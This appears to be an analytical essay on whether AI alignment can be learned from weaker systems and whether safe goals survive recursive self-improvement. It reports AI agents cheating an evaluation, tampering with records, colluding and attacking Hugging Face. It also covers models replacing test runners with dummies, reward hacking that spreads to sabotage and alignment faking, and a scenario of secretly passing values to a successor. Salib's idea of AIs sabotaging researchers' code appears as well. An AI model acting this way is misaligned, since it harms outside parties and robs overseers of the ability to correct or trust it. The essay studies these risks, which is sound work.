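Yudkowsky claims that alignment has to work on the "first critical try". A try is critical if the system is capable enough to kill everyone if misaligned, leaving nobody to correct the mistake. People can run any number of experiments on weaker systems beforehand, and he expects them to learn plenty from them. But they can't train a dangerous system by letting it kill its operators and then penalizing it.

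He also estimates that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, so even a careful leader has a deadline. He thinks humanity would be in grave danger even with unlimited time but only one attempt, or with unlimited safe attempts but a deadline. Arguing that people would have more attempts therefore doesn't answer him unless they would also have time to use them.

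Part of the argument is true by definition. If anyone builds a system that could take over the world, there will be a first one, and nobody will have tried a safety method on such a system before. But a first attempt can succeed if enough of it has been rehearsed. Apollo 11 landed on the Moon on the first attempt, after Apollo 10 had flown its lander to within about 15 kilometres of the surface and earlier missions had practised most of the other manoeuvres. So the argument has to assume that rehearsals with weaker AI systems will differ in important ways from using a safety method on a system that could take over. It also has to assume that failure would be irreversible, but a misaligned system that is only slightly stronger than its opponents might still lose.

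Unlike the Apollo crews, who knew which flight was the landing, an AI developer might mistake the critical attempt for a rehearsal, because it can't measure exactly how capable an AI would have to be to take over.

### Why good behaviour in weaker systems may not last

Yudkowsky expects the rehearsals to mislead for several reasons. A more capable system has options that a weaker one lacked, so a problem that engineers suppressed earlier can come back. Other problems may not show up until the system is dangerous. For example, nobody can observe what a system does with a realistic chance to replace its makers until it has that chance.

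He also expects AI systems to behave better on purpose to fool the people training them. He suggests that, knowing nothing else, we might guess that this problem comes about halfway through the order in which the problems of superintelligence appear. About half of the problems would then appear only after systems had begun to deceive their testers. He makes clear that this is a guess, but he is right that the order matters, because tests are less likely to reveal problems that arise after deception has begun.

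In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky contrasts AI with cars. Engineers crash test cars, and the results give a good idea of what would happen on the road. A fault that the tests miss tends to cause a handful of accidents and then a recall. Karnofsky gives four reasons why passing a test would be weaker evidence of safety for AI.

Karnofsky names one difficulty in testing AI systems after Lance Armstrong, the cyclist who looked unusually clean until investigators exposed his doping years later. Suppose developers notice that their systems give false answers, change the training, and then catch fewer false answers. The systems may have become more honest, or they may have become better at lying or at judging when a lie would be discovered. Test results would improve the same way in each case. Karnofsky points out that a system that behaves whenever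 it might be caught could still be useful if audits are frequent enough.

Audits help less with what Karnofsky calls the King Lear problem. Two of Lear's daughters flatter him while he is deciding who will inherit his kingdom, and show their contempt once he has given it away. An AI system might likewise behave well for as long as people can shut it down. In 2015 American regulators caught Volkswagen programming engines to cut their emissions only during laboratory tests, and Karnofsky guesses that independent tests on the road helped to expose the company. The equivalent test for an AI system would be too dangerous to run, because it would give the system a real chance to disempower humanity.

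Karnofsky's remaining reasons concern the gap in ability between the systems people can study and the ones they fear. Systems too weak to deceive anyone reveal little about deception, much as mice are an imperfect guide to human medicine. And even if systems of roughly human ability were safe, nobody has experience with anything far more capable than people.

The problem of weak test subjects has eased since he wrote. In a written version of Christiano's Hinton Lectures of November 2026, Christiano and the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who provides an introduction, describe models that increasingly cheat, lie and even manipulate people to get high scores. Researchers can now study such behaviour directly, while it is still survivable. But they have also run into the Armstrong problem, because penalising models for cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly.

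All this could leave researchers rushing to fix failures late. While systems are weak, simple fixes work and the problem looks manageable, so companies have little reason to pay for research on failures that nobody has seen. When those failures appear, researchers have to start work on them with the least time left and when the systems are most profitable.

### Learning from smaller failures

Christiano has long been more hopeful. By 2013, others were quoting his view that each hard problem will probably follow a slightly easier, less damaging one. In a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky's list, he accepted that alignment has to work on the first critical attempt, but rejected the claim that people could learn little from earlier failures.

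Such a series might begin with a chatbot that flatters its users. Later, a coding system might fake its test results, then an agent might hide its actions from a monitor, and eventually an agent might try to keep itself running on a company's servers. Each failure would embarrass the developer or lose it money, so even a selfish company would have a reason to fix the problem, and each fix would be practice for the next one. If the steps are small, the first system that could take over the world will be only a little more capable than one that people have already brought under control.

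The best reply is that a small step in capability can produce a large change in behaviour. Generals whose army is slightly too weak to seize power have good reason to wait, but they may attempt a coup once it grows slightly stronger. Until then, an observer would see the army grow steadily and remain loyal. But this assumes that the generals judge their strength well. If some AI systems are reckless or bad at estimating their chances, they will try to seize power too early and fail, which will warn people of the danger.

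People also have to fix the cause of a failure, not just the instance they saw. In 2016 OpenAI described a boat-racing program that had learned to go round in circles hitting targets, because this scored more points than finishing the race. It was a harmless warning about systems that pursue the score instead of the task. Ten years later, developers still had the problem, with much more at stake.

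### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer security cheated to get a good mark, as Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) recounts from Christiano's first lecture. They tampered with records, took over the computers running their evaluation, and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

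According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th, and OpenAI found on the 20th that its agents were probably responsible. In August, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, published an investigation of the agents' behaviour. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the scoring worked.

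An optimist can point out that this is very much what Christiano's argument predicts. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"* (2026), he says that this and similar incidents caused "very small-scale harms". The agents' goal was narrow. Investigators published detailed accounts within about six weeks, and OpenAI paused some of its training. Nobody died, and companies now have a vivid example of a failure that had previously appeared mostly in essays and small experiments.

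The dates support a darker reading. The victim made the attack public four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents. Hundreds of agents had been cooperating through a channel that wasn't supposed to exist, and they did so during an evaluation, when a developer has most reason to be watching. The agents happened to attack an outside company, which could raise the alarm. If they had stayed within OpenAI's systems, the discovery might have taken longer.

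Christiano thinks that the incident followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except mainly that the agents didn't come to treat people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. He told BetaKit that similar behaviour in very powerful systems, trained on a wider range of tasks, might do irreversible harm. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suspects that many people will doubt the step from an incident that a company can clean up to one that it can't. He lists ways the stronger version might still end well, such as the system getting its reward and then no longer seeking further control, or people noticing in time.

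Each reading seems right to me about a different part of Christiano's older argument. A smaller failure did come before the catastrophic one people fear. But it stayed small because the agents' aims and abilities were limited, since OpenAI's monitoring did not stop it in time. Anyone who plans to learn from such failures has to assume that somebody will notice them, and OpenAI was slow to recognise this one.

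### How many repairs fit into the warning

Suppose noticing, diagnosing and fixing a failure takes 6 months, and the first clear warning comes 36 months before anyone could build a system able to take over. Developers can then complete 6 repairs, one after another. If AI progresses four times as fast as they expected, the 36 months shrink to 9, which leaves time for one repair and half of another.

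To see the effect of losing repairs, suppose also that each repair removes half of the remaining faults. These numbers are invented, except for the speeds of 1.3, 2 and 3, which are METR's low, central and high figures for recent progress at Anthropic.

| Speed of AI progress, compared with expectations | Months of warning | Complete repairs | Share of faults left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 6 | 1/64 |
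| 1.3 | 28 | 4 | 1/16 |
| 2 | 18 | 3 | 1/8 |
| 3 | 12 | 2 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 9 | 1 | 1/2 |

The problem is equally hard in the top and bottom rows, and the engineers are equally skilled. They leave 32 times as many faults in the bottom row because they have fewer chances to correct them.

The example assumes that a repair always takes the same time, but AI might shorten repairs too. If repairs speed up as much as progress does, developers can again make all six. But some parts of a repair may not speed up. Suppose developers spend two of the six months waiting for the failure to appear in ordinary use, and AI does the other four months' work ten times as fast. A repair then takes 2.4 months, so developers can complete three in 9 months.

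Developers can also work on several faults at once, in which case the table would be too pessimistic. The table applies best when each fault becomes visible only after developers have fixed the one before it. Deception is a likely example, because developers have to stop a system from faking its results before they can learn much from them.

In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI identified its agents about a week after the attack ended, and outside investigators had an explanation five weeks after that. So 6 months may be too long an estimate for noticing and diagnosing a failure that does visible damage to somebody else, though fixing it may take far longer. Ten years after the boat example, Christiano and Wiblin say nobody can yet count on any of the available remedies for cheating.

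### How fast AI research is speeding up

AI companies tend to report how much of their research AI does, which is not the same as how fast the research goes. Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's research in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to ratings by the company's own models. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration*, published in September, that by its own measurements it had an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI aims to have a full AI researcher by March 2028.

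If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the company would move only about 1.35 times as fast (1 divided by 0.74). The true figure could be higher, because AI also helps with the work it doesn't lead, or lower, if the tasks it leads weren't the ones delaying everyone else.

METR tried to measure the speed directly in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which its researchers spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed staff. The public findings rely on an index that combines many test scores from Anthropic's released and unreleased models. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that capabilities on well-specified tasks are improving about twice as fast as they did between March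 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

The researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the change. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they attribute about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty. Most of the help comes from AI assisting human researchers, although METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

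This has changed Anthropic's official position within a few weeks. The company meets the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In September it had not found a sustained doubling. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that on 10 November the company told investors it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models". According to a document from the day before, the company's newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, does not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Anthropic's determination is therefore partly a forecast, and it would be wrong to cite it as an observation that the rate of progress has already doubled.

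Anthropic's documents gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times for Claude Opus 5.5 and then 1.7 for Haiku 5.5, and METR estimated 1.9 a few weeks later. This increase is less dramatic than it looks. METR's figure is higher because it included newer unreleased models, so the rise from 1.7 to 1.9 partly reflects better data. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz grants that someone who looked only at the public models could have argued for a single jump, with the first Mythos model, and no lasting change of pace, but he thinks the internal models rule this out.

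There are other reasons to be cautious about the doubling. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and AI may be improving faster at those than at the untidy work that makes up much of research. METR also warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace look like an acceleration. And outsiders can't check most of the argument, because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers go faster.

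Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI is speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much". He also notes METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. But estimates of the acceleration can also be too low. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR found Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated it.

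### From a doubling to an explosion

Even a doubling would imply that AI makes individual researchers much more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

A model's capability depends on the compute used to train it and on how well its software uses that compute. If compute grows no faster than before, software has to account for all the extra progress. If each used to contribute one unit of progress, doubling the total from 2 to 4 requires software to contribute 3, so it must improve three times as fast. If software used to contribute twice as much as compute, it must improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra allows for a factor of anywhere from two to three.

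Software progress needs both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter about equally, so that progress rises with the square root of each. Without extra compute, making progress two to three times faster would then take four to nine times as much labour. Ideas also get harder to find as people use up the easy ones, which raises her guess to about ten times as much labour, equivalent to each researcher doing ten days' work every day.

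Anthropic's staff report something similar. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Cotra finds the match striking, but I would give it little weight, because METR itself treats these polls as very weak evidence and her own figure could easily be several times too high or too low.

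Cotra writes that if the acceleration feeds on itself, the naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Her own model also shows why this isn't guaranteed. A fourfold speed-up, the one that left time for a single repair, would require software to improve 5.5 to 7 times as fast as it used to. On the same assumptions, that would take 30 to 50 times the labour, without accounting for ideas getting harder to find. AI would have to become several times more useful to researchers than it is now just to double the pace once more.

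That may happen. METR saw no sign that algorithms, data or compute would block further progress in the next 12 months, although it changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times and isn't confident in its current one. The best available estimate for one leading company is about twice the old pace, which would already reduce the number of repairs from six to three on the invented numbers above.

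### What Christiano thinks now

Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026, a few days after METR's report. He said there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", meaning that AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer stop them. He sees some risk even in the next six to 12 months. He thinks the chance would be "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He expects the actual risk to be lower because he doesn't expect them to go that fast, but he still calls it exceptionally high.

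He stressed that these numbers don't come from a model, and they are easy to mix up because they are estimates of different things. In September, Infobae notes, he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 per cent within one year and 15 per cent within three. On Patel's podcast in November, he said the risk over the next year looked more like 10 per cent than 1 per cent. He gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. The coin-flip estimate assumes a race at full speed, so it isn't his forecast for the world as it is.

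He changed his mind mostly because of the pace of AI progress. He now thinks a sustained acceleration is about two-thirds likely, up from half two months earlier. He cites a test made up of freelance jobs that take a person about ten hours. In a year, the share of these jobs that AI systems completed acceptably rose from under 2 per cent to about 40 per cent. He also believes that AI made more progress in mathematics during October than people had made in the previous decade. In BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he asks what would happen if machine learning advanced in the same way. He concedes that machine learning is messier than mathematics and depends more on compute, but it also attracts far more money and attention.

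Christiano's other reason is METR's report, so his shift doesn't independently confirm what METR found. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he was speaking for himself.

Christiano's earlier gradualist claim was about the order in which problems arrive, and it has held up fairly well. Systems cheated on tests before they attacked other companies, and they attacked other companies before any of them tried to take over a country. He now says that we have seen roughly what we might expect to see shortly before something really bad happens, but this doesn't mean he has converted to Yudkowsky's view. Warnings can come in the order he expected and still come too quickly for anyone to act on all of them.

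Christiano and Yudkowsky still differ on how much people can learn from weaker systems. They differ less on how much time is left, and Christiano says his most obvious forecasting mistake was to expect slower progress. A developer whose safety plan depends on having time for several more repairs could easily be making the same mistake.

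## Whether safe goals would survive repeated self-improvement

Suppose a developer finishes its repairs in time and builds an AGI with safe goals. If that system then improves itself recursively, the goals have to last through every generation, and the first system's safety doesn't guarantee that they will.

### Why a successor has to learn its goals again

An exact copy of a safe system would have the same goals but also the same abilities, so a more capable successor has to differ from it somewhere. An engineer could improve other parts of a traditional program without changing the part that states its goal. A neural network has no separate part for its goals. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which are adjusted during training, and nobody knows how to find the weights responsible for its goals and move them into a larger network. Whoever builds the successor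 therefore has to instil the goals again through training.

Training can instil the wrong goal even when the rewards are right. Peter Salib's *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) describes a system that researchers rewarded for opening locked chests, each of which used up a key. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key helped the system earn more reward. The researchers then gave it twice as many keys as chests, and it still collected every key before opening the last chest. It had learned to value keys for their own sake, an error researchers call goal misgeneralisation. A successor trained on its predecessor's exact rewards could likewise learn a different goal that fits those rewards equally well.

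Self-improvement can also change the safeguards. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that a system may revise the procedure that selects its successors, for instance by relaxing its acceptance criteria. People would then have to recheck any guarantee they had established for the old procedure.

### Twenty generations

In the simplest model, each generation keeps its predecessor's goals with the same probability q, and lost goals never come back. The chance that n generations all keep them is then qⁿ. If q is 0.95, the chance for 20 generations is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36.

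Checking makes a large difference. If developers catch and repair 80 per cent of the failures, the chance of losing the goals falls from 1 in 20 per generation to 1 in 100, and the chance of keeping them for 20 generations rises to 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. To raise it to 0.9, developers would have to cut the failure rate to about 1 in 190. Jack Clark of Anthropic uses the same arithmetic in The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. He calculates that a 99.9 per cent accurate alignment technique falls to roughly 95 per cent after 50 generations and around 60 per cent after 500.

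The checks could improve as people learn what to look for, or get worse as the systems become harder to understand. In the table, q stays at 0.95 and only the share of failures that developers catch and repair changes. All these figures are invented.

| Share of failures caught and repaired | Chance that 20 generations keep the goals |
|---|---|
| None | 0.36 |
| 80 per cent throughout | 0.82 |
| 80 per cent at first, falling by 4 points each generation | 0.55 |
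| 80 per cent at first, rising by 1 point each generation | 0.90 |

The model also treats failures as independent. If failures have a common cause, it underestimates the chance of getting through a long series of generations. For example, the training method might have an even chance of being sound (q = 1) or shaky (q = 0.9). The average q is still 0.95, but the chance of getting through 20 generations without any checks is now about 0.56, because half the time nothing ever goes wrong.

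The 80 per cent in the example would be too high for flaws that a system and its checker share, because a predecessor that inspects its successor may overlook a flaw it has itself. A comment in *Scalable oversight at Resolution* raises this worry about automated alignment research, where similar models would make similar mistakes and nothing independent would correct them.

Developers could also avoid passing goals from one generation to the next by training every generation against the same written description of what people want. A failure in the seventh generation then needn't affect the eighth. Each generation, including the twentieth, would have sound goals with probability 0.95, though the chance that all twenty did would still be 0.36. But this works only while people control the training, since a seventh generation with bad goals might tamper with the training of the eighth.

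Nobody knows the real value of q, which would depend on the system and how people trained it. Experiments on current models can show whether traits pass between systems without anyone intending it, and whether ordinary training can damage a model's good behaviour.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a preference through data unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the procedure. The researchers gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a love of cats, and had it answer unrelated requests, such as continuing a list of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on those answers and asked it about the trait. The student often had the same favourite animal as the teacher, although the training data contained only numbers.

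The effect is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same original model, and a short calculation helps explain why. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting point by a small shift d, and let the matrix J describe how the outputs on the training data respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. Training the student to reduce the squared difference moves its weights in the direction JᵀJd. The dot product of this direction with d is dᵀJᵀJd, the squared length of Jd, which can't be negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher or, at worst, gets no closer, whatever the data are about. Cloud and colleagues proved a result of this kind, but only for a sufficiently small step from a shared starting point, so it doesn't cover a successor with a different design.

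In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) followed a trait through ten generations of models. They trained copies of a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to prefer owls, and had each of these teachers continue 30,000 lists of numbers. They discarded any answer containing more than digits and punctuation and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. They then used that copy's numbers to train the next, and so on. When asked to choose an animal, the teachers mentioned owls in every answer, the first generation in 55.6 per cent and the tenth in 21.1 per cent. The original model mentioned them in none of 300 answers.

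These percentages count answers within a lineage, not lineages that kept the trait, so they aren't estimates of q. But they cast doubt on the assumption that the rate of loss is constant, because the first step removed almost half of the behaviour and each later step removed about a tenth of what remained.

Vo and colleagues also measured how far each model's internal activity had shifted towards the teachers'. When they removed the standing instructions that normally precede a conversation, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, but its internal activity was still shifted towards the teachers' on every question. When they added this shift to the original model, it began to mention owls in about 19 per cent of its answers, also without the instructions. A tester who looked only at the tenth generation's answers without the instructions would have concluded that the trait had gone.

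This is a problem for monitoring methods such as the Goal Drift Index in *SAHOO* (2026), which looks for changes in the meaning, wording, structure and distribution of a model's outputs during self-improvement. Such an index can't detect a trait that the outputs don't reveal. The internal measurement did better, but the researchers had access to the teachers when they built it and already knew that the trait involved owls.

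Subliminal learning may matter less for real successors than these results suggest. The open-model experiments mostly use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and also when the added set was too small or too large. The effect also depended on the standing instructions. At the best setting, a student named wolves in about 50 per cent of answers with the usual instructions and 13 per cent without them, compared with 9 per cent for the untrained model. Vo and colleagues also used LoRA, and chose two of their three lineages because unusually many of the teachers' answers passed the filter.

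But Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 using OpenAI's training service, whose training method OpenAI doesn't disclose. The effect also appears beyond numbers. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), models passed on preferences through faithful paraphrases of ordinary text. Two of the five preferences were passed on strongly, two weakly and one not at all.

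*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student may also acquire a related trait instead of its teacher's own. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), 53 of 56 students trained only on numbers came to represent unrelated images as closer to the teacher's trait. The shift was similar whether the teacher loved, hated or merely thought about the trait, although students of teachers that hated owls rarely named the owl as their favourite. A developer who checks a successor only for its predecessor's known faults could therefore miss a new one.

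### When a model trains on its own outputs

Small faults do not necessarily grow as each generation learns from the last. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave a model a persona or a belief and trained a series of successors, each on its predecessor's outputs. With ordinary training on examples, the trait mostly faded or stayed the same. In the rare cases where it grew, the model usually became less coherent too. The trait grew reliably only when they kept training the same model to prefer its own outputs, and this growth vanished when they started each cycle from a fresh copy.

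*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) reports a more worrying result from continual training. The researchers used the same model as teacher and student. The teacher saw a harmless extra phrase, such as "Excellent", and the student learned to reproduce the teacher's predictions without seeing the phrase. The updated student then became the teacher for the next round. The researchers trained on 20 harmful requests, all of which the original models had refused or answered safely.

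The models gradually stopped refusing. On a separate test of 440 unsafe questions, compliance rose from 26 to 94 per cent in Phi-4 and from 31 to 97 per cent in Qwen3, which both have 14 billion weights. When the researchers replaced the fixed phrase with a simulated user who praised the refusals, compliance still rose from 31 to as much as 64 per cent. The damage was worse in larger models. Performance on tasks such as mathematics did not fall, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen no problem.

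Abdel Sadek and colleagues could also produce the effect with harmless requests alone, but randomly chosen ones didn't work, so they used an already misaligned model to help find suitable ones. They reported the stage of training that scored worst on validation questions. The result therefore doesn't mean that every round of self-training makes a model less safe. It also concerns refusals, and a model can become less likely to refuse requests without acquiring a plan of its own.

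The finding that fresh starts prevent faults from growing could reassure a developer somewhat, but fresh starts don't remove the trait, as the owls show. No successor in these experiments was much more capable than its predecessor, let alone its designer, so the experiments leave out the change that matters most in recursive self-improvement.

### Learning to cheat

Training can also reward bad behaviour directly. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks from the company's own training. The researchers first gave a model invented documents about ways to cheat. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, on tasks it could pass by cheating.

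Yudelson and Ivanov summarise the result in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*: in tests unrelated to the coding tasks, the models that learned to cheat also sabotaged work, cooperated with malicious actors and pretended to be aligned. If this is general, a successor could lose its good goals because of a fault in the exercises meant to make it a better programmer. The researchers found three remedies that worked: preventing the cheating, giving the model more varied safety training, and telling it during training that cheating was acceptable, so that it didn't learn to see itself as disobedient.

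Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with four open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The models often learned to cheat, but the broader misalignment was inconsistent. Among the models that had read the documents and learned to cheat, the average rate of misaligned behaviour ranged from 5.7 to 12.8 per cent. Much of this came from a single test of whether the model would frame a colleague, where rates ranged from 15 to 65 per cent.

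In two of the four models, misalignment rose after they had read the documents but before they had cheated. The documents may be responsible for part of what looks like an effect of cheating. Golechha and colleagues also tried a common setting that penalises a model for moving far from its original behaviour. Some models then cheated while their written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. These models showed less misalignment, but their cheating would have been harder to catch by reading their reasoning.

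Yudelson and Ivanov left out the documents and trained two models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on a wider range of tasks, letting them discover the cheats themselves. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating, and it learned to replace the test-running program with a dummy that always reported success. Both models then cheated more often on some unfamiliar tasks, but training made essentially no difference to their results on the same six tests of broader misalignment that Anthropic had used. The researchers think the models learned only a set of tricks, though they acknowledge that their training may have been too weak to cause broader misalignment.

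Judging by these studies, models will probably learn to cheat if training rewards it. Whether this also corrupts their other goals seems to depend on the model, the documents it was trained on and the details of training. That makes q hard to estimate, because a model's goals could survive one round of training and be lost in the next after a seemingly minor change.

### Would a capable system protect its own goals?

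So far we have treated the system as passive in its training, but a sufficiently capable one might influence what goals its successors have. Suppose its goal is to cure diseases, and it can build a successor with the same goal or one whose goal is to win at chess. It would build the first, because it judges the choice by its current goals, and the second would be a disaster for those goals. A parent would refuse a pill that made her cleverer but indifferent to her children for the same reason. If this argument is right, q should rise as systems become more capable, because each generation has a reason to preserve its goals and a better idea of how to do it.

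According to *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, Everitt and colleagues showed formally in 2016 that idealised agents preserve their goals under certain conditions. Real systems might not meet those conditions. A system whose only goal was to raise the number on its reward counter would have no reason to reject changes that made the number easier to raise. A system with unclear or conflicting goals might have no settled way to choose which ones to keep.

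A system that wants to preserve its goal may also be unable to. It has to predict what training will do to a successor more capable than itself, and Löb's theorem rules out one attractive way of proving that the successor can be trusted. Even a simple-sounding goal may become unclear when the successor understands the world differently, much as people had to decide what counts as death once machines could keep a heart beating.

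A system that protects its goals will protect bad ones too. In the simple model, developers catch 80 per cent of failures and repair them, but a misaligned system that protects its goals would have a reason to resist the repair or hide the need for it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) includes a test question about such a case, in which a model is in charge of designing its successor. The model can align the successor with the official specification, or secretly pass on its own values while making evaluators think it has followed the specification. A model that protects its goals would have a reason to choose the second option whenever its values differ from the specification.

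### Salib's argument that AI would hold back

Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that the difficulty of alignment should itself slow self-improvement. If nobody knows how to align a more capable system, an AI that builds one risks creating a rival with other goals, so he thinks it would have the same reason to hold back as people do. When he writes that an AI "fears" a successor, he means only that it would act as if it were afraid.

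An AI may fail to pass on its goal even if it gives its successor the same reward rule. Salib imagines a system that makes paper clips and gets credit only for those it makes itself. A more capable successor with the same rule would get credit only for its own clips, so the two would compete for metal. The original could instead base both systems' rewards on a shared count of clips. But training may have taught the original to value bending metal, because that was how it earned its reward, while the successor discovers that casting clips is more efficient and comes to value casting. The original would then regard the successor as a failure even though it makes more clips. To pass on its real goal, the original would have to find that goal in its own weights, which is a large part of the alignment problem that people face.

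Whether an AI holds back depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: recognising the danger, improving itself and aligning what it builds. Salib considers all six possible orders and thinks this one is by far the most likely, because almost anyone can grasp the danger, few people can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. Such an AI would understand the risk before it could improve itself, and would wait until it had solved alignment. In 2024 Salib therefore predicted that progress would level off for a time once AI reached roughly human ability, at least if the decision were left to the AI systems.

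The proviso matters a great deal because people decide whether to train the next model. AI systems have no veto, though they do a growing share of the research. Salib accepts that people could push AI past human level themselves, including by running millions of human-level systems together, and he excludes systems with no awareness of their own goals from his argument. METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled doesn't refute him, because present systems may not have reached the level he had in mind. But he notes that GPT-4 could already explain the risks, including the risk that one AI poses to another. Later models can too, and they still help build their successors, so being able to state the danger evidently isn't enough, and a system also has to care whether its goals outlast it.

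An AI could improve itself without retraining, by running on faster chips or making copies of itself. Salib replies that copies with self-centred goals would compete, and that an AI which wanted better hardware might have to do something as conspicuous as building a chip factory. He adds that a large increase in speed alone could change what a system wants. These replies have some force, but an AI could delete each copy after a short task, before its goals had time to diverge, or rent computers instead of making chips. Hundreds of agents cooperated in the attack on Hugging Face, and although that was one narrow task, it counts against the idea that systems running in parallel will usually treat one another as rivals. With enough speed and copies, an AI might do the work of a large research laboratory without taking the risk that Salib describes.

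Simple goals may also be easier to pass on than human values. An AI that wants as much computing power as possible could test whether a successor acquires it, while people disagree about what they want and struggle to write it down. The AI could also run experiments on copies of itself that nobody could run on a person. Salib replies that training produces messy goals and that a system may be unable to read its own. That seems right for systems like today's, but a system doesn't have to preserve every detail. It may accept a successor that shares most of its goals if the successor can achieve far more.

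How much risk an AI should accept in building a successor depends on what happens if it waits. Suppose it has a 20 per cent chance of achieving its goal without a successor, an 80 per cent chance with an aligned one, and no chance with a misaligned one. Building the successor is worthwhile if the chance of aligning it is above 25 per cent (0.2 ÷ 0.8). If a rival AI is catching up, or the developer will soon replace the system anyway, waiting might leave it only a 4 per cent chance, and the threshold would fall to 5 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show how an AI that fully understands the danger could still go ahead, as competing companies might.

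Salib hopes that AI systems would cooperate better than people do. They might inspect one another's code, exact copies could guess what each other would do, and at first there would be very few of them. He also suggests that they might stop people from building more capable AI by corrupting data and planting bugs in researchers' code. Such sabotage might delay a dangerous successor, but the systems would already be deceiving and overriding their developers, which is a large part of what people hoped to avoid.

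His argument is more reassuring if the first system is aligned. That system would share people's interest in a safe successor, and it could refuse to help build one until it knew how to make the successor safe. People would have to align only the first generation, because each later one would be as careful about the next. But this works only if every generation judges its own abilities well and the company listens when a system advises it to stop.

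If the first system is misaligned, its caution delays self-improvement only until it can align its successors. Salib argues that if alignment were easier than improving AI, people would probably solve it soon too, since they can already improve AI. But the AI wants to pass on goals that already exist in a working system, which it can study and compare with its successor, whereas people have to get the right goals into a system for the first time, with no example to copy. A reliable way to transfer goals would help people once they had an aligned system. Until then, it would let a misaligned system keep q close to 1 and pass its goals to every later generation.

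## Whether AI systems could solve the safety problem for us

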